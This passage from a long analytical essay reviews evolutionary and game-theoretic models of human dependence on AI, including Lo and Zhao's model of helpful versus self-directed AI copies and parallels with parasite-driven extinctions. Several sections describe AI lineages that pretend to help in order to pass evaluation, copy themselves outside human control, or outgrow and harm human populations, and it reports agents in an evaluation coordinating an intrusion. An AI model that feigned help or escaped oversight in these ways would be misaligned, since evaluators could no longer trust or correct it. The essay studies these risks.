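Hochberg is less alarmed by such a change. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's account, he calls it "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many earlier transitions reduced autonomy yet led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But the whole can be stable even when some of its parts fare badly, just as a body stays healthy partly by killing cells it no longer needs.

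Human survival can mean that our descendants continue to exist, that people live out their lives, or that they go on making their own decisions. A composite of humans and AI could keep human descendants in existence indefinitely without securing either of the other two. Rainey says a human society organised like a beehive, with a few people breeding and the rest serving them, would be "truly horrific" to people alive today. A composite in which AI controlled human reproduction would deserve much the same judgement. Our descendants would still exist, but most people who ask whether humanity will survive AI probably hope for more than that.

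In many mutualisms, both partners keep some independence, and Rainey allows for this if people team up with separate AI lineages. This could preserve human lives and choices, but either side could also leave more easily.

### A test for parasitism

*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) models a user, a chatbot and the user's surroundings as three players in a game. The user has a task that depends on those surroundings, such as driving. Examining them takes more effort than asking the chatbot, but the chatbot is less reliable and learns about the surroundings only from what the user types. The paper describes a vicious circle in which users who ask more often become worse at finding things out for themselves, and so ask even more.

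Each player in the simulation has two states. The user either knows the task well or doesn't, the chatbot's underlying model is strong or weak, and the surroundings are complex or simple. Hu-Bolz and Stovold chose weights for how much each state affects the others, and a learning algorithm found which kind of prompt benefited the user. They averaged the results of 50 runs. One of their measures, transfer entropy, is how much one player's past improves predictions of another's next state when the second player's own past is already taken into account.

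With one set of weights, the user strongly influenced the chatbot, but the chatbot hardly influenced the user. Hu-Bolz and Stovold call this one-way flow parasitic. But they had given the chatbot's influence on the user a weight of only 0.1, which by itself would raise a 50% chance to about 52.5%, so the chatbot's weak influence was nearly an assumption. One-way flow can also be harmless, as when students learn more from a lecturer than the lecturer learns from them.

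Hu-Bolz and Stovold acknowledge that they have not calibrated their model with real-world data. The model therefore can't be used to answer the question in the paper's title, though it points to something to measure.

The next model in *Parasitic Masquerade* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2026) divides a whole society into expert users, casual users, cooperative machines and extractive machines. Each group is so large that its members respond to group averages instead of particular individuals. Users must spend effort to investigate their surroundings, and those who know little must spend more. In the parasitic scenario, machines influence casual users more strongly, experts influence them less, and casual users get noisier information.

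Casual users appear to do well in the parasitic scenario. Their average knowledge starts at 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most end up near 0.85. Average uncertainty among users also falls further than in the mutualistic scenario, to 3.10 instead of 3.36 (complete ignorance would be 3.91). Hu-Bolz and Stovold then removed the links between people and machines and reran the model to see how much each side had affected the other. Under parasitism, people affected machines far more than the reverse. They conclude that parasitism can look like productive learning because casual users do learn, although the machines determine what they learn.

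The warning is reasonable, since good test scores can hide dependence, but the model doesn't establish it. In the model's equation for beliefs, effort always moves users towards the truth, and there is no way for a machine to teach them something false. The claim about what users are learning is therefore an interpretation.

The same settings can also lead to either mutualism or parasitism, depending on how much casual users know at the start and how noisy their information is. If real societies behave like this, a partnership could turn parasitic without any change in the AI.

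### A model of governed mutualism

Chakraborty asks when a partnership between humans and AI would be stable. In this model, each side supplies things the other needs. People provide data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, for example, and AI provides prediction and physical help. The model scores the state of society as

J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC.

Here *S* is safety, *U* is mutual usefulness, *R* is how easily people can reverse what happens, *D* is AI's freedom to develop and *C* is conflict. The Greek letters are weights. Chakraborty assumes that society always moves in the direction that raises *J* fastest, so *J* can never fall.

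If the restraints on growth are stronger than the mutual reinforcement between humans and AI, the model has a single stable outcome, which society reaches from any starting point. The restraints include governance, penalties for conflict and each side's own limits. Mutual benefit works against stability because each partner's growth increases the other's.

In a simpler version with one variable, *x* changes at the rate *b* − *ax* − *x*³, where *b* is outside support and *a* is restraint minus reinforcement. If *b* is 2 and *a* is 1, *x* settles at 1 wherever it starts. If *b* is 0 and *a* is −1, so reinforcement is stronger than restraint, *x* settles at either 1 or −1, depending on which side of zero it started.

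Chakraborty also simulated a simpler system that tracks human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. With moderate governance, an index of coexistence reached 0.991 out of 1. Without governance, it was 0.320 and AI dominated. Excessive governance prevented domination but held back useful AI, and the index was 0.352.

In another test, Chakraborty varied the initial levels of AI development and governance across 1,225 combinations. Of these, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination and 7.0% to a state in which neither side gained much. The outcome depended mainly on how developed AI was at the start. The percentages would change with a different range of starting points, so they are not probabilities for the real world. The results also show that the simulated system has at least three stable outcomes, so the proof that there is only one doesn't apply to it.

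Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of a stylised model and notes that the model leaves out strategic behaviour and hidden information. Both matter a great deal if an AI can hide what it is doing.

### Stability without selection

The most important assumption in Chakraborty's model is that society moves towards a state that is better for everyone. Competition doesn't reliably do this, as the models of races between developers illustrate. An evolutionary model would have to replace *J* with the rate at which each kind of AI spreads, and changes that increase one may not increase the other.

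A partnership is stable in Chakraborty's sense if it recovers after a disturbance. Evolutionary stability also requires that no new variant can invade. Suppose people and a helpful AI have settled into a good balance, and a variant appears that gives people slightly less and uses the resources it saves to get itself copied. The original partnership might recover from every shock to trust or governance and still be replaced by the variant.

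No such variant can arise in these models. Chakraborty's simulations represent AI development as a single quantity that rises or falls. Hu-Bolz and Stovold decide in advance which machines are extractive, and they list as an open question whether extraction could emerge by itself. Testing whether selection would produce a partnership requires a model with AI lineages that depend on people to some degree, differ in how they treat them, and grow at different rates as a result.

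## A model of when dependence protects people

In November 2026, Lo and Zhao, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a model with these features to find out when Butler's conjecture would hold. In their model, dependence makes AI helpful only if people give more support to the AI systems that help them than to those that don't. Even then, selection may favour less help than people need to survive.

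### The set-up

The individuals are again equal amounts of computing power, here called copies. In each generation, or release cycle, each copy is either helpful or self-directed. A helpful copy provides a service to people, such as public health work, and gives up a fraction *c* of the resources it could have used to make more copies. A self-directed copy uses all its resources to make more copies. Each lineage passes on the proportion of its copies that are helpful. Lo and Zhao call the helpful copies "aligned", but the term describes only their behavior and doesn't imply that they have good intentions, or any intentions.

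Copies share weights, hardware or energy supplies, so a single failure can hit all of them at once. Such a failure occurs in each generation with probability *p*. Afterward, a copy leaves successors only if people or the lineage's own systems restore it. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. If *s* is 1, they restore every helpful copy and no others. If *s* is 0.5, they restore both kinds equally often, so a copy gains nothing by helping.

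Each copy that people restore leaves *hH* successors. The lineage's own repairs add *hA* successors for every copy, whether or not that copy is helpful. The ratio *hA*/*hH* measures how well AI can recover without people.

### Helping as insurance

Helping slows a lineage's growth in every normal generation, so helping can spread only if it benefits the lineage after a failure. Suppose the chance of failure is 2% per generation, helping reduces a lineage's successors by 10% in each normal generation, people restore copies with perfect accuracy, and AI can't repair itself. Fifty generations will include one failure on average. The table gives the final size of five lineages after 49 normal generations and one failure, if each restored copy leaves one successor. The sizes are percentages of the size a lineage that never helped would have reached without the failure.

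| Share of copies that help | Final size |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 7.4% |
| 40% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 0.6% |

The lineage that never helps is the largest until the failure wipes it out. The lineage that always helps loses nothing in the failure, but it has already given up a tenth of its growth 49 times. A lineage in which a fifth of the copies help does best, because it gives up little growth in normal times and keeps enough copies to start again after the failure.

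The principle comes from earlier work on animal and human behaviour. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, describe animals that nest in either a valley or on a plateau. Sunshine, which comes three times out of four, kills the young on the plateau, and rain drowns those in the valley. Each animal's young are therefore most likely to survive in the valley. In a simulation, the type that always nested there grew from 10 animals to almost 16 million in thirteen generations, then died out the first time it rained. The type that chose the valley 75% of the time had about 174 million members by generation 25, far more than any other type.

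The insurance argument works only because all copies share the same risk. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) explain in *Alignment by Socialization* that if each copy faces a separate risk, a large lineage is already diversified, and it does best when all its copies take the action with the higher average return. With separate failures, helping would spread in the example above only if each restored copy left almost five times as many successors as a self-directed copy leaves in a normal generation. So the argument applies best to AI whose copies could all fail together, for instance because they run on one company's weights and depend on the same data centres.

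### Why shared benefits are not enough

Butler's reasoning suggests a simpler route, in which helpful AI makes people healthier and richer, so they can build more data centres and AI grows faster. But those data centres will also run AI that did nothing to help.

Suppose one lineage gives up 10% of its growth to help people, and the resulting prosperity raises every lineage's growth by 20%. The helpful lineage now multiplies by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 each generation, up from 1.00, while a rival that doesn't help multiplies by 1.20. The helpful lineage therefore shrinks by 10% relative to its rival each generation, just as it would if helping had brought no prosperity.

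In Lo and Zhao's model, AI could depend on people completely and still evolve to give them nothing, because helping spreads only if the lineage that helps gets something its competitors don't.

### How much help selection favours

When people provide only repairs, the share of helpful copies that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth is

helpful share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*hA*/*hH*)/*r*.

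Here *r* = 2*s* − 1 is how much more likely people are to restore a helpful copy than a self-directed one. The formula requires *s* to be above 0.5. The share is zero if the formula gives a negative number and one if it gives a number above one.

The first term is the value of helping as insurance, which rises with the risk of failure and falls with what a copy gives up to help. The second term subtracts for people's mistakes, because self-directed copies that get repairs anyway have less reason to help. The third subtracts for AI's own repairs, which protect every copy whether it helps or not.

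With *p* at 0.02 and *c* at 0.10, the first term is 0.20, so at most a fifth of copies will help. The share reaches a fifth when accuracy is perfect and there is no self-repair. At *s* = 0.9, *r* is 0.8 and the second term is 0.98 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.12, which lowers the share to about 0.08. The next table adds self-repair.

| Accuracy (*s*) | Helpful share when *hA*/*hH* = 0 | When *hA*/*hH* = 0.05 | When *hA*/*hH* = 0.10 |
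|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 9% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 90% accuracy, helping disappears once *hA*/*hH* passes about 0.06, when AI can do only a sixteenth of what people can do to restore it. Even with perfect accuracy, helping disappears at about 0.20. In this example, AI stops helping long before it can do without people, which is a serious problem for anyone who expects dependence to keep AI friendly until then.

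People also have to be accurate roughly 85.5% of the time before any copies help, even if AI cannot repair itself. That is demanding because they must tell real help from apparent help and act on what they find.

Selection for helping is also weak. At 90% accuracy and with no self-repair, the best lineage outgrows one that never helps by only about 0.2% per generation. If the best lineage started a thousand times smaller, it would take at least 3,400 generations on average to catch up, or 850 to 3,400 years if each generation lasts three months to a year. The formula therefore predicts where selection would eventually lead, which may be far from how AI behaves in the next few decades.

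### Paying for help in normal times

People can also reward helpful AI with money, data or hardware when nothing has gone wrong. Let *B* be the size of the reward as a fraction of what a self-directed copy normally earns. Lo and Zhao find that every copy in the fastest-growing lineage will help if *r* × *B* is at least *c*. This resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's rewards in place of relatedness.

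At 90% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough. A smaller reward has a partial effect. With a 5% reward and no self-repair, the helpful share rises from about 8% to 21%.

Rewards seem more promising than repairs, because AIs that help people would benefit from rewards in every generation, but from repairs in only one in fifty. If the reward makes up for what an AI loses by helping, its ability to repair itself doesn't matter either. Cowen's argument that people will spread the AIs that please them relies on rewards of this kind.

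Accuracy is still essential, though. If people reward the right copies only 60% of the time, the reward has to be 50%, and El and Zou's experiment is some evidence that buyers reward persuasive falsehoods too. The reward also has to remain large compared with AI's other income. If AI systems earned most of their resources by trading with one another, the same payment from people would have less effect.

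### How AI could stop needing people

A lineage can also prepare for failures by spending on self-repair, such as backups and spare hardware. Lo and Zhao compare the return on this spending with the return on helping people. For each unit of normal growth that a lineage gives up, helping brings *r* × *hH*/*c* additional successors after a failure, which is 8*hH* at 90% accuracy and a cost of 10%. If the same spending on self-repair brings more, the fastest-growing lineage spends nothing on people.

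The change is sudden. The best lineage puts nothing into self-repair while self-repair is even slightly less productive than helping, and stops helping altogether once self-repair is slightly more productive. A simulation of 100,000 AI generations showed the same pattern. If real AI behaved like this, its record of good conduct would give people little warning. They would learn more by tracking the resources AI needed to repair itself.

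AI can also outgrow human help without any new technology. If people's total capacity for repairs is fixed, for example by the number of engineers and spare chips, then doubling the number of AI copies halves each copy's share of that capacity and doubles *hA*/*hH*. If the ratio starts at 0.01 and people are 90% accurate, helping disappears once the AI population has grown a little more than sixfold.

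If AI can keep growing without human repairs, helping eventually disappears for good. If it can't, the AI population cannot grow without limit, and helping may or may not return. In one simulated run, failures repeatedly reduced the population until human help was plentiful again, and helping came back each time.

This dilution affects some kinds of repair more than others. A replacement chip can go to only one data centre, but a software patch can restore a million copies as easily as one. If most repairs are patches, growth in the AI population would do much less to weaken the incentive to help.

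### Free riding among people

Checking which AI systems deserve support takes effort, and if helpful AI benefits everyone, people who never check benefit too. Lo and Zhao treat checking as a heritable human trait that slightly slows population growth among those who have it. When everyone benefits equally, people who check become rarer in each generation, and eventually helping no longer gives AI systems an advantage.

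Checking can survive if the people who do it keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only when enough others check too. In the example with a 2% failure rate and a 10% cost, even if AI has no self-repair and the people who check never make a mistake, more than 71% of the population must check before any copies help. If they are right nine times out of ten, more than 89% must check. Below these levels AI gives no help, so checking leaves people worse off.

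People can learn to check or give it up within a year, so treating checking as an inherited trait is unrealistic. They can also pay a regulator to check for everyone, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result. But the free-rider problem doesn't depend on inheritance. In Bashir and colleagues' model, users copy whichever strategy earns the most, and they also stop checking once developers are safe.

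The firm that runs a failed system will often decide whether to restore it, and it has a strong private reason to decide carefully. But it will want to restore the systems that make money, whether or not they benefit the public. A society of competent firms could therefore still have a low *s*.

### How much help people need

To find out whether the favoured amount of help is enough, Lo and Zhao add an equation for the growth of the human population:

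human growth = γ + Λ × [*f* × β₊ − (1 − *f*) × β₋].

Here γ is the rate at which the human population would grow without AI, and *f* is the share of AI copies that help. β₊ is the good done by helpful activity, and β₋ is the harm done by self-directed activity. Λ is people's exposure to AI, which increases with the amount of AI per person.

If exposure can rise without limit, people need the helpful share to exceed β₋/(β₊ + β₋). This threshold is one half when help does as much good as self-directed activity does harm. The helpful share in the worked example is well below that. With 20% of copies helping, help would have to be more than four times as powerful as harm, and with 8% it would have to be about twelve times as powerful. If exposure has a ceiling, people's own growth can offset some of the harm, so they need less help.

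Selection can therefore favour some help, but not enough for people to survive. Suppose people need 10% of copies to help and AI has very little capacity for self-repair. Accuracy must then exceed roughly 91.5% for people to survive, but only 85.5% for selection to favour any help. Between those two figures, AI would keep providing services to a human population that was dying out.

The outcome is this stark only if the AI population can outgrow the human population without human repairs. In that case, both populations grow without limit when the helpful share is above the required level, and the human population shrinks towards zero when the share is below that level.

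### Simulations of the two populations

Lo and Zhao simulated a case in which human repair capacity is proportional to the human population, with no dilution. A growing population gives AI more reason to help, and more help makes the population grow faster. If the population is shrinking, the same feedback can speed up the decline.

In one setting, failures occurred in 10% of AI generations, helping carried a 20% penalty, people were 98% accurate, and AI could repair itself. People needed 32% of copies to help. That much help was worthwhile only if human repair capacity was almost six times AI's own, and at the start it was too small. But AI was scarce at first and did little harm, so the human population could grow. The outcome depended on whether it grew enough before AI became abundant.

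In 52% of 1,000 runs, people reached the required share within ten human generations, or about 250 to 300 years, and the feedback then kept them above it. In Lo and Zhao's example of success, five failures struck AI in the first human generation, and people reached the required share in the fourth. In their example of the opposite outcome, only one failure struck in the first generation. AI multiplied faster, the human population began to shrink, and the helpful share fell to zero.

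Both runs started from the same point with the same probabilities, so their outcomes differed only by chance. People did better when AI failed more often early on, since this gave them time to build their capacity for repairs. Deliberately slowing AI's growth might have a similar effect, though the simulations did not test this.

In another setting, AI could not repair itself and people were only 80% accurate. The helpful share was 20%, again below the required 32%. AI multiplied and the human population declined. With fewer people to make repairs, each failure destroyed more AI, until the AI population collapsed. People's exposure to AI fell and their numbers recovered, and then AI began to grow again.

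Lo and Zhao also prove that, assuming exposure has a ceiling, AI that depends entirely on human repairs cannot drive the human population permanently to zero. If people could no longer make repairs, the next failure would wipe out all the AI. With a 2% risk of failure per AI generation and fifty AI generations in a human one, the chance of this happening within a single human generation is 64%.

This is the model's strongest support for the idea that dependence protects people, and the protection holds even when AI does far too little to help them. But it works through a collapse in human numbers, and it sets no lower limit on how far they can fall. The model treats population as a continuous quantity, and the simulations track its logarithm, which can never represent zero. In the model, a human population could therefore fall to a thousandth of a person and still recover. In reality, the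 last few thousand people might die in an epidemic or a bad winter before AI's decline could save them.

### Selecting for the appearance of help

People could penalise AI that doesn't help, for instance by refusing to deploy it, rather than rely on repairs and rewards. Lo and Zhao analyse this case with four types of AI: one is self-directed, one helps, one pretends to help, and one copies itself outside human control. In their example, helping reduces growth by 10%, pretending by 15% and escaping by 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of helpful and self-directed copies. The table gives each type's growth relative to a self-directed copy that faces no penalty.

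| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Pretending | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

A light penalty is a smaller loss than helping, so self-directed AI still wins. A moderate penalty makes helping the best strategy. A severe penalty also hurts the helpful copies that evaluators misjudge, so helpful AI falls behind the pretenders, which take a loss to avoid all penalties. In this example, real help wins only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

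Better evaluation does more good here than heavier punishment. If evaluators misjudged 5% of copies instead of 10%, real help would win under any penalty from about 11% up to a total ban. If pretending took less effort than helping, no penalty would make real help win. This result depends on pretending taking more effort, which may not be true of a model that can simply describe its work in flattering terms.

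This model leaves out learning, which could speed up the process. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao show that when agents test variants of themselves against a flawed standard, testing more variants leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their measured performance improves. Selection on real results can eventually correct the population, but perhaps slowly.

People can enforce penalties only if enough of them can manage without AI. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, more than 40% must be independent for penalties to make helpful AI outgrow self-directed AI. In another part of the model, independence slows human population growth in normal times but protects people when AI fails. If it slows growth by 30% and AI fails in one human generation out of ten, selection favours a third of people being independent. More reliable AI would lower that share, which could weaken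 people's control over AI.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed people to take part, and that people could lose their influence as machines replace them, even if no AI tries to seize power. Lo and Zhao add a reason why people might not keep the skills they would need to resist. Their explanation depends on human birth rates, but people could lose these skills much faster by not practising them.

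Good behaviour that people have bred into AI may not last once human control ends. If people then support all AI equally, failures are rare and helping reduces an AI's reproduction by 5%, the ratio of helpful to self-directed AI falls by about 5% with each AI generation. If there are fifty AI generations in a human one, the ratio falls to about 8% of its starting value in one human generation.

If people still favour helpful AI, its share can decline so slowly that several generations could live with apparently friendly AI without learning whether it would stay friendly. In three simulated cases, the helpful share averaged at least 87% during the first human generation after control ended. Selection was moving it towards 48%, 38% and 20%, but it typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels. The 20% level was below the one-third share that people needed in that example.

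### How well the assumptions hold

The prediction of human decline relies heavily on the human growth equation, in which Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI harms people rather than deriving that harm from competition for land, energy or jobs. If AI that ignored people were harmless, β₋ would be zero and people would survive without any help. Hendrycks gives reasons to expect harm, as do Müller and colleagues, but the model adds no evidence for them. The model also measures human success by population growth, so a large population that lived badly would count as a success.

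Unlimited growth is another strong assumption. Chips and electricity limit AI, and no human population can grow forever on one planet. If AI's growth levelled off early, its harmful influence might never reach the level that makes the human population shrink, and human repairs might never become too thinly spread to matter. But limited resources could also bring AI and people into direct competition, which the equation does not represent.

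The model may also understate AI's dependence on people. In the model, people affect AI's growth only through repairs, rewards and penalties, so between failures AI multiplies just as fast when hardly anyone is left. In reality, AI firms would lose customers and power stations would lose staff well before that point. Adding these effects would slow AI's growth as the human population fell, but it would not by itself make AI more helpful, because a shrinking economy would hurt helpful and self-directed lineages alike.

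The insurance mechanism requires each copy in a lineage to act independently, so that some copies help while others don't. But copies of one model with the same instructions may behave much more alike than that. Lo and Zhao also consider the extreme case in which all the copies in a lineage do the same thing in each generation. Selection then favours either always helping or never helping.

This makes the conditions far stricter. With a 2% failure rate and a 10% cost, people would have to be more than 99.4% accurate even if AI had no capacity for self-repair. If people were perfectly accurate, AI's own capacity could be at most about 0.6% of theirs, compared with 20% when copies act independently. If these conditions held, though, every copy would help.

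Real agents seem to fall between the two extremes. Brennan and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents in a 2026 OpenAI evaluation used a shared software registry as a message board, and that about 700 then took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. Their behaviour was clearly not independent, but it was not uniform either, since investigators also recorded refusals and restraint.

Brennan and colleagues also point out that a small lineage can die out even when it divides its copies between two actions. If each of ten copies has a 20% chance of helping, there is an 11% chance that none is helping when a failure strikes. This hardly matters for a model with thousands of copies, but it could matter for a new variant with only a few.

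Nobody has estimated the model's parameters from data. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations, with failure rates from 0.1% to 5%, costs from 2% to 50%, and required shares from 10% to 90%. They also varied how accurately people judged and supported AI, and assumed no self-repair and no rewards. Selection favoured enough help for people in 2.4% of the combinations. A reward of 20% raised this to 36.4%. In a separate test with AI's repair capacity set at a tenth of people's, selection favoured no help at all in 95% of the combinations.

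These percentages depend on the ranges that Lo and Zhao chose, and Lo and Zhao warn against reading them as probabilities. With more frequent failures, less burdensome help, better accuracy and a lower required share, the 2.4% became 99.7%. Comparing the cases is more useful, since it suggests that rewards help a good deal and that a little self-repair does a lot of damage. The failure rate is especially uncertain, because there is no record of failures that destroy every copy unless someone restores it.

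## Whether AI could destroy the people it depends on

In Lo and Zhao's model, AI that depends entirely on human repairs can't wipe people out for good, because the AI collapses first. Boudry similarly points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct.

His exception was the large animals that our ancestors wiped out towards the end of the last ice age. Our ancestors' varied diet probably contributed to those extinctions, as well as their intelligence. A hunter that eats only one species goes hungry as that species becomes rare, but people could live on plants and smaller game and still kill the last few large animals they came across. They didn't need the animals they destroyed, so the exception is a poor guide to AI that still needs people and a better one to AI that doesn't.

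### How parasites can drive their hosts extinct

A parasite usually starts to die out before it can wipe out its host species. Suppose 1,000 animals live in a valley and each infected animal infects two others. If halving the population halves how often animals meet, each infected animal will infect only one other once 500 are left. Below that number the disease dwindles, and the population can recover.

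*Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) describes several ways this protection can fail. A reservoir host, which is another species or life stage that carries the parasite without much harm, can keep infecting the vulnerable species as it declines. Transmission can also stay high as hosts become rare. Animals look for mates even when there are few of them, so a sexually transmitted disease may spread about as well among 100 animals as among 1,000.

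A parasite that can survive outside its host, for example in water or on cave walls, can wait for another host to arrive. Bad luck can also wipe out a population once it is very small. If a disease kills each animal with a probability of 80%, the chance that it kills every animal is about 1% in a group of twenty and about 33% in a group of five.

The amphibian chytrid fungus exploits most of these gaps. It causes a fatal skin disease, but it infects many species and some of them tolerate it. Its spores swim through water to new hosts, and the amphibian trade helped to carry it around the world. *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues, 2019) linked the fungus and a close relative to the decline of at least 501 species, or 6.5% of known amphibians. Of these, 90 have certainly or probably died out in the wild, and another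 124 have lost more than 90% of their numbers. The declines peaked in the 1980s, one to two decades before anyone identified the disease.

The second case comes from Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, where two native species of rat were abundant in 1887. Black rats arrived in about 1899, apparently by ship, and may have brought fleas that carried a trypanosome, a single-celled blood parasite. People then saw sick native rats crawling along footpaths, and within nine years both species were gone. Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, tested 21 museum specimens for the parasite's DNA. They found it in six, including two native rats caught after the black rats arrived, but not in three native rats caught before then.

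The evidence is suggestive but limited. Two laboratories agreed on only one of the two infected native rats, and the three earlier specimens all belonged to the other native species. But most black rats survive the infection, so they would have been a good reservoir for it.

Extinctions like these are rare. McCallum and colleagues cite a count in which infectious disease accounted for only 31 of 833 animal and plant extinctions (less than 4%). They think the true figure is higher, because biologists can seldom test for a disease once its host has disappeared. The record is particularly sparse for mammals. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* (2013) reports that only one study met its criteria for disease as the main cause of a species' extinction.

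Parasites that live on a single host species seem even less likely to wipe out their hosts. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* (2006), a paper on an infectious cancer of Tasmanian devils, mentions no known case in which such a parasite had driven its host entirely extinct. The cancer could become the first, because devils pass it on by biting, often while mating, so it may keep spreading even when they are scarce. However, devils can mount an immune response to the tumour, and genes related to resistance have evolved quickly.

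AI that depended only on people would resemble a parasite with a single host. For as long as AI has no other means of survival, the biological record favours Boudry, because the parasites that killed the frogs and the rats could also live elsewhere.

### Evolutionary suicide

A population can also cause its own extinction, even without a change in its environment. In what biologists call evolutionary suicide, a population that could have survived evolves a trait that makes its survival impossible (*Evolutionary suicide*, 2005). *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2015) studies a process in which natural selection drives a population to extinction.

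*The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology* (Rankin, Bargum and Kokko, 2007) describes the usual example, in which herders graze cattle on shared land. Each herder gains from adding another animal, but all of them share the loss of grass, so they keep adding animals until they destroy the pasture.

The same thing can happen through selection alone. Suppose a fixed number of animals share a pasture, and the grass left at the end of each season grows back by 30%, up to the most the land can hold. A herd of restrained animals eats 20% of the grass, which then recovers fully. A herd of greedy animals eats 50%, so the grass shrinks each season. Each greedy animal eats 2.5 times as much as a restrained one and leaves 2.5 times as many offspring. If greedy animals start as 1% of the herd, they will make up half of it after five seasons and 99% after ten.

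The damage appears late. When half the herd is greedy, 92% of the grass is still there, but five seasons later only 19% is left, and after fifteen seasons about 2%. Greedy animals do better than restrained ones in every season, even when the herd is close to starving, and few restrained animals remain by the time the loss is obvious.

Many populations stop short of collapse. Trees that compete for light, for example, put growth into tall trunks that could have gone into seeds. A wood of shorter trees would be more productive, but the tall wood survives. Rankin and colleagues point out that the gains from taking more resources often shrink, because an animal can use only so much food or territory. Competition may also ease as numbers fall.

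Some populations do collapse. The bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* forms cooperative structures that release spores. Cheats that don't help build the structures produce more spores of their own, so they spread, and the population can then die out. Biologists have observed this kind of collapse in microbes as well as in models. Nobody knows how common it is in nature, partly because biologists can't study a population that has already died out.

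### Why restraint needs separate groups

Selection can favour restraint if there are many herds, each in its own pasture. Greedy herds ruin their land and die, and animals from restrained herds can move in once the grass has recovered. If there are a hundred pastures, one collapse removes about 1% of the animals, most of them greedy, but if there is only one, no other herd is left to move in after the first collapse.

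Berngruber, Lion and Gandon (2015), in *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies*, tested this with a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. The mild strain killed about 40% of the cells it newly infected and lay dormant in the rest, so the cells passed it on when they divided. The deadly strain killed 96%. The researchers put equal numbers of cells infected with each strain onto films of healthy bacteria. They left some films undisturbed and mixed others to different degrees.

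The deadly strain's success relative to the mild strain's fell about a hundredfold after the first day on the undisturbed films, but rose about fivefold on the most thoroughly mixed ones. The mild strain had made the cells around it immune to further infection, which kept the deadly strain away from fresh hosts, but mixing broke up these protected areas.

Separation doesn't always favour restraint, though. In another experiment with bacteria and a virus, Leggett, Wild and colleagues found that a limited supply of hosts favoured viruses that killed faster (*Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, 2017). Those viruses spread less, but killing quickly may have given them an advantage over rivals inside the same host.

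The theory also depends on conditions that people may not meet. Lion and Boots (2010), in *Are parasites "prudent" in space?*, show that in simple models local spread favours restraint only when hosts die and are born quickly enough. Human populations turn over slowly, and they expect restraint there only from diseases that leave long-lasting immunity. Visher, Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*, add that even where hosts live in separate groups, harsh strains can do well for a time at the edge of a spreading epidemic.

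Humanity is more like the mixed films than the undisturbed ones, because the same few AI models serve people on every continent. If AI ruined the whole human population, there would be no other human population with less harmful AI to replace it, so selection could not favour the less harmful AI.

Firms are different, because there are millions of them. If an AI system bankrupts the companies that use it, companies that use other systems can survive, and those systems will spread instead. Selection could therefore produce AI that avoids harming its corporate customers but damages something everyone shares, such as public trust or a stable climate. This is an inference from the biology, and nobody has tested it.

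### What AI still needs from people

Field records, experiments and well-studied models support the claims about parasites and pastures. Applying those claims to AI is conjecture, because no AI system has ever ruined a population it needed. Much more is known about what AI needs today.

The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan. Those factories use machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells them. ASML relies on many suppliers for mirrors, lasers and other parts. Chip factories are already highly automated, but they still need engineers to keep them running. Automating one part of this supply chain doesn't remove the need for people in the others.

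Data centres also need constant electricity. Batteries and diesel generators can keep them running through a power cut for hours or days, but after that someone has to deliver fuel or repair the grid. Technicians replace broken chips, cables and cooling pumps. Müller and colleagues observed in 2026 that people still maintain the machines AI runs on.

If all this work stopped, most data centres would probably shut down within days or weeks. A few with their own solar panels or a nearby dam might keep running until their parts wore out. If a tenth of their working machines failed each year and nobody replaced any, 35% would still be working after ten years and 12% after twenty.

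Chip-making also depends on the wider economy. The engineers need food, their children need schools, and the factories need miners, chemists and ships. A society that had lost most of its people or its trade probably couldn't make advanced chips. AI might therefore begin to fail while billions of people were still alive, much as the disease in the valley dwindled when 500 animals were left. This is the best reason to extend Boudry's reassurance to AI. Such a threshold probably exists, but nobody has estimated where it lies.

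The gaps that McCallum and colleagues describe have counterparts in AI. A group that profited from AI systems while they ruined everyone else, such as one rich country or a few firms, could act as the reservoir, because it would keep supplying those systems with chips and power, as tolerant frogs keep the fungus going. Machines that took over human jobs in the supply chain, as in the gradual replacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe, could also keep the systems supplied.

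Software spreads over a network just as easily when few people are left, as long as the network still works. Stored weights can last for years without a user, as spores can without a host. Only the last case, a small host population, does not apply for now, because there are more than eight billion people.

AI's dependence on an industry also protects some people more than others. AI that relied on power engineers and chip designers would lose little, at least directly, by harming people who did neither job.

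### Planning AI and short-sighted AI

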